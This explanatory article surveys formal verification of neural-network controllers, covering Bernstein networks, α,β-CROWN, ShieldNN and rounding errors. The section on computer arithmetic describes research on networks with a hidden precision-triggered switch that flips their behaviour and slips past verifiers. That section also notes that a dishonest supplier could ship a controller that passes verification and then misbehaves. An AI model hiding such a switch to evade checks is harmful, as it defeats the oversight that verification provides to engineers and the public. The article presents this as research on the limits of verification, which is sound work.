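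These proofs address only whether the robot has tipped forward by at least one radian (57 degrees) at one particular step. From a state certified as safe, the modeled robot is below that angle at that step but may fall later. The 2018 theorem, by contrast, covers all later steps. The model also doesn't always match the simulator closely. In four of the falls, the approximate path stayed very close to the recorded one, but in the fifth it drifted outside the smaller of the two boxes of starting states under study. Albool and Shoukry replayed states from the inner set in the simulator but don't report how many led to a fall.

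The TinyBERT case also involves a substitute, a Bernstein network that Albool and Shoukry trained to imitate the last part of the language model. The two agreed on 99.2% of the test sentences. Albool and Shoukry then took 43 sentences that both had classified correctly, left one word free in each, and drew a box around that word's numerical representation. Within each box, BernBRS calculated an inner set, where the imitation is certain to keep the correct label. The 6,321 substitute words are those that fell inside a box. They made up less than 1% of the combinations of word and sentence tried, and all but one lay in an inner set. For example, replacing "brutal" with "ruthless" in a favorable film review left the label positive. TinyBERT's matching test results are good evidence that the imitation is faithful on these words, but the tests didn't cover the rest of each box.

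### General-purpose verifiers

Engineers who already have a trained network may not want to rebuild it from Bernstein units. The main alternative is α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier that won the international neural-network verification competition in 2022. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it on controllers.

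α,β-CROWN also works with bounds, but it keeps the inputs in the formula instead of reducing everything to ranges. For the invented robot, max(0, x − 2) is at least x − 2, so the next position is at most x + 1 − (x − 2) = 3. For x between 0 and 4, max(0, x − 2) is at most x/2, so the next position is at least 1 + x/2, which is at least 1. These two bounds give the exact range, 1 to 3, without splitting the set of states. When the bounds are too loose to settle a question, it splits the set and tries again, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

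The verifier accepts almost any formula made of standard operations, so an engineer can put the controller, the physics and the specification into one expression. The physics no longer has to be linear, as it did in 2018. The engineer can then prove properties that hold for all future time by checking a single step, for example with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. For the invented robot, the distance from position 3 is a Lyapunov function. If the verifier proves that such a quantity always shrinks, the machine must approach its goal, though the proof may not show how long that takes. Li and colleagues also describe how to train a controller together with a neural network that serves as its Lyapunov function. Their approach, like Shoukry's, moves part of verification into training, but it lets the designer keep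 ReLU or other standard units.

It is unclear how much Shoukry's special networks gain over the best general tools. Albool and Shoukry left out two recent methods, PREMAP and INVPROP, because they work only on ReLU networks. The CROWN method they tested splits only inputs, while α,β-CROWN can also split on individual units. A fairer test would train a ReLU controller and a Bernstein controller to perform a task equally well, then verify each with the best tool available for it. The quadrotor experiment comes closest to this, but it compares only the tightness of the bounds, using methods from 2023.

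## Controllers designed to be safe, in theory and in trials

An engineer can try to make a controller correct by construction instead of checking it once it is finished. Shoukry lists a framework for this as the contribution of his CAREER project, and Sun and Shoukry describe such a method in a 2021 paper.

### Ruling out dangerous controllers before training

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Within each piece, the command is u = Kx + b, where x is the state and K and b are fixed. Each pair (K, b) is a control law. Sun and Shoukry divide the possible states into regions and the allowed control laws into groups. For each combination of region and group, a program computes where the machine could be one step later, starting from any state in the region and using any law in the group. The computed set may be too large, but it includes every state that the model can reach.

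Their illustration has three ordinary regions (q1, q2 and q3), an obstacle, a goal, and two groups of laws (P1 and P2):

- From q1, laws in P2 can lead into the obstacle, so the algorithm permits only P1 there.
- From q2, neither group can lead into danger, so it permits both.
- From q3, both groups can lead into the obstacle, so q3 itself counts as unsafe.

The algorithm then treats unsafe regions as obstacles and repeats the check until it finds no more unsafe regions. In this example, the robot can safely start anywhere in q1 or q2. The 2018 algorithm rejected a region if the one controller under study might make a dangerous move from it, but the 2021 algorithm rejects a region only if every group of laws might, because the designer can still choose which group to use.

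Sun and Shoukry next train a small network for each safe region. Training can push a network's control laws outside the permitted group, so a projection step adjusts the last layer's weights to bring the control law of every linear piece that overlaps the region back into the group, while keeping the change in the commands small. The hidden layers alone determine the borders between the pieces, so changing the last layer doesn't move them. This makes the projection a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Finally, units with fixed weights join the small networks into one and switch on whichever belongs to the robot's current region.

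In Theorem 10 of the paper, Sun and Shoukry state that a modeled robot that starts in a safe region will not be inside an obstacle at any later time step. The theorem also gives a condition for reaching the goal: each small network must send every state in its region to a region closer to the goal. Projection can't enforce this condition, because a move between two regions may be possible from only part of the first. If the finished controller doesn't meet it, the engineer can retrain just the small networks responsible. Sun and Shoukry conclude that their method removes the need for verification after training, which is true of avoiding obstacles but not of reaching the goal.

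### Simulations and a small robotic car

Sun and Shoukry simulated a wheeled robot on two floor plans, using two state variables for its position and one for its heading. They used 552 regions for the first plan, 904 for the second, and 160 groups of laws for each. They trained small networks, each with four hidden units, on examples from a conventional controller that plans ahead. The process took about 16 minutes for the first plan and 26 for the second. All the paths they show avoid the obstacles and reach the goal.

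For comparison, they trained three ordinary networks on the same examples without any safety constraint. The largest had three hidden layers of 128 units. For each network, they found starting positions that led to a crash, and their own controllers avoided crashing from those positions. They report no crash rates, so it is unclear how often the ordinary networks fail. They also didn't compare their method with a safety filter or with training that rewards safe behavior.

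The physical trial used PiCar, a small robotic car with a Raspberry Pi computer. A motion-capture system measured the car's state, and Sun and Shoukry accounted for errors in their model by including a bounded disturbance when they computed the reachable sets. The car drove several laps of a track without violating its safety specification. They don't report the number of laps or the size of the disturbance, and they tested no other controller on the car. The trial shows that the method can run on real hardware, but it is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

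The computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables. In a separate test on a simple linear system, two variables required 69 regions and about a second, while ten required 17,664 regions and 2.8 hours. Each additional pair of variables quadrupled the number of regions. At that rate, a robot with 17 variables, like the Half-Cheetah, would need about 2.3 million regions.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) compute reachable sets only along the robot's candidate paths instead of mapping the whole state space. During training, they penalize networks whose reachable sets grow large. They tested the approach on systems with up to 72 dimensions and on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block. The drawback is that their guarantees cover only a limited time ahead, whereas Theorem 10 covers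 all later steps.

### A filter for existing controllers

In *ShieldNN* (2020), Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, including Shoukry, designed a safety filter for a car that must avoid a stationary obstacle. The filter relies on the kinematic bicycle model, a simple vehicle model in which the car has one front wheel and one rear wheel and can change its steering angle instantly.

The design starts with a barrier function, a quantity that is zero or more only in safe states and that the filter must keep from falling below zero. Ferlez and colleagues use:

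h = (σ·cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/R − 1/r

Here r is the distance to the obstacle, R is the required clearance, and ξ is the car's direction relative to the obstacle. The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much extra room the car needs when it is heading toward the obstacle. In the experiments, R was 4 meters and σ was 0.48, so h reaches zero at 4 meters if the car is pointing directly away from the obstacle and at 7.7 meters if it is pointing straight at it.

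The filter limits how fast h can fall in proportion to its current value, so h never drops below zero. A program first proves that a suitable steering angle exists for every direction the car might face. A small ReLU network then lets safe steering commands through and replaces unsafe ones. Because h doesn't depend on speed, the filter can steer the car but not brake.

Ferlez and colleagues tested the filter in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a curved road with motionless pedestrians. They trained three controllers by trial and error and ran each one 200 times with the filter and 200 times without it. They then repeated the test with the pedestrians in slightly different places. The table gives the share of runs in which the car hit a pedestrian:

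| How the controller was trained | Original places, no filter | Original places, filter | Shifted places, no filter | Shifted places, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians, no filter | 99.5% | 0.5% | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 8.5% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Pedestrians and filter | 44% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

They summarize this as a reduction of 99.4% to 100%. The 0.5% is a single run out of 200. Even with no collisions in 200 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, by the same formula that applies to road miles. Without the filter, the third controller did much worse than the second, probably because the filter had prevented the crashes it would have learned from. An engineer who trains a controller this way has to be sure the filter will always be working.

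Ferlez and colleagues believe the remaining collisions happened because CARLA's car doesn't move exactly as the bicycle model does. This is plausible, but the difference would have to be large, because the filter should keep the car at least 4 meters from a pedestrian and a collision is possible only within 2.3 meters. They don't report checking this by replaying the collisions in the bicycle model.

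### When the model is wrong

Shoukry concedes on his poster that the real machine may not match the model, a problem that both Sun and Shoukry's car and the ShieldNN simulations raise. The robot on the track with a wall at 5 shows how large a mismatch has to be to matter. From any position between 0 and 4, its controller takes it to a position between 1 and 3. If a sloping floor, which the model leaves out, also pushes it by up to 1 per step, it ends each step between 0 and 4, so the proof still works. A push of 1.5 can carry it from 3 to 4.5, which is short of the wall but outside the region that the proof covers. A push of 2 can carry it from 3 to 5, into the wall.

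Timing can cause a mismatch too. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, lists uncertain timing among the practical limits of autonomous systems. If one command arrives late and the invented robot repeats the previous one, it still stays between 0 and 4. Two late commands in a row can take it from 2 to 3, then to 4 and into the wall.

The usual reply is to include a limit on the model's error in the proof, as Sun and Shoukry did for PiCar, but someone has to supply that limit. If engineers measure the error on a sample of drives, the proof depends on a test result, and the largest error they measure may not be the largest possible. Shen and Chou's newer method has the same difficulty. It represents sensing errors, modeling errors and outside disturbances as a box of possible starting states, and someone must supply the size of that box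 as an input to the calculation.

Setting the limit too high also causes problems. If the engineer allows for pushes of up to 2, the hypothetical robot has no safe starting position. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports that participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop worried that exaggerated worst cases could make systems overly cautious and therefore less safe. Even so, a proof with an explicit limit is useful because it replaces the question of whether the robot will ever crash with the question of whether anything ever pushes it by more than 1, which engineers can investigate directly.

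Shoukry's Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems Lab also aims to identify the environments in which a system is guaranteed to work and to predict failures in real time. An operator who knows those environments can tell when not to rely on the proof, for instance on a steep floor. But designers can list only the conditions they have thought of, and somebody has to notice when one no longer holds.

A monitor can help by comparing the robot's actual position with the model's prediction after each step. If a push of 1.5 moved the invented robot to 4.5, the monitor could stop it before a larger push came. But if the first unexpected push were 2, the robot would hit the wall before the monitor could react. Monitors also need accurate measurements. PiCar had a motion-capture system, while a car on the road has to rely on its own sensors, which may be the source of the error. Sun and Shoukry say their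 method removes the need for monitoring during operation, but this holds only while the real error stays within the limit they assumed.

Shoukry's poster proposes "blame analysis" for failures that happen anyway, but doesn't describe a method. One could feed the recorded commands into the model. If the model also predicts a crash, the fault is in the proof or the software. If it predicts safe behavior, the model or the sensor data is probably wrong. The ShieldNN collisions would be a good first case.

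### Errors in computer arithmetic

Proofs about neural networks usually treat every number as exact, but computers round. In a common 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 evaluated from left to right gives 0, because the format can't represent 2^53 + 1 and the computer rounds it to 2^53. The same sum rearranged as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this effect to hide a switch inside networks that recognize handwritten digits. One network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly with 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% with 32-bit arithmetic. They tried four kinds of hidden switch on eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, which is part of α,β-CROWN. Every verifier missed at least two kinds, although one of those two never activated in any computing environment they tested. A dishonest supplier could in principle sell a controller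 that passes verification and then misbehaves on the car's own chip.

Szász and colleagues built these networks to deceive. Accidental rounding differences are much smaller. *TAO* (2025) measured typical differences between devices of 10^-6 to 10^-5 in three large networks, with no build-up from layer to layer. The invented robot can tolerate a push of 1, so errors this small would not affect it. But a proof needs an upper limit on the difference, and these measurements are averages.

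Engineers can prove such a limit because rounding, unlike wind or a sloping floor, follows known rules. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) shows how to do this for networks that use coarsely rounded numbers, by enclosing each rounding step as tightly as possible between two parallel lines. The safety proof must then include the limit. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* points out that safety proofs tend to assume exact arithmetic, while tools that compute limits on rounding errors tend to assume that the exact network is safe.

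*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) treats control as a game in which one player chooses the commands and the other disturbs the sensing, the computation and the machine's response. A proof that the first player can always keep the machine safe guarantees safety for as long as the machine runs, despite rounding errors and the other disturbances.

Engineers can also verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) warns that general software verifiers scale poorly to large networks, but this may matter less for small controllers. Szász and colleagues see more promise in fixing the hardware, number format and order of operations in advance, so that the verifier can follow exactly the same steps as the network. That should be easier for a controller on a dedicated chip than for software that runs on many kinds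 of computer. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) applies the correct-by-construction idea to overflow, a related fault in which a number becomes too large for its format. The method keeps the network's internal values away from the range where this can happen.

### What the specification leaves out

ShieldNN also made the car hit the curb more often. By the end of training, the controller with the filter was doing so in 30% of runs, compared with 8% for the controller trained among pedestrians without the filter. The specification covered only the pedestrians, and steering away from them often sent the car toward the side of the road. Ferlez and colleagues suggest extending the guarantee to the road's edges. That would fix this omission, but they found it through simulation rather than proof.

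In a few tasks, engineers can write down the right answer for every case. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) work on simplified versions of a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A huge table lists the correct advice for each combination of inputs, such as distance and bearing. The researchers train a network to reproduce the table, check every entry, and store the ones it gets wrong in a smaller table that overrides it. Their best networks get at least 97% of entries right. Together, the network and the smaller table always give the same advice as the original table, but take up almost a thousand times less space for horizontal maneuvers and more than ten times less for vertical ones.

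Their check covers only the points listed in the table, not the values in between, and the system would copy any mistake in the original. It also takes distance and bearing as given. Shoukry's trials relied on similar assumptions and didn't require either system to recognize a pedestrian in a camera image. PiCar got its position from motion capture, and ShieldNN got the pedestrians' positions from the simulator.

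This is a serious obstacle to proving a road car safe, because nobody has a formula for determining which images contain a pedestrian. *Science of Safe AI* lists such properties among those that formal verification often cannot handle. Researchers can prove that small changes to an image's pixels won't alter the network's answer, but the workshop participants noted that in practice the changes come from rain, fog or people altering the scene.

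One reply is to treat perception mistakes as another error of limited size. The invented robot stays safe if its sensor misreads its position by up to 1. If the sensor is off by 2, the robot can read its position as 2 when it is at 4, and drive into the wall. This approach suits a sensor that measures distances slightly wrong, but not a camera system that fails to detect a pedestrian.

The workshop participants also suggested using AI models that handle both text and images. Engineers could then write a requirement in ordinary language and have the model check it against a picture. That would make requirements easier to state, but the checker would itself be a neural network, with no proof that it recognizes pedestrians.
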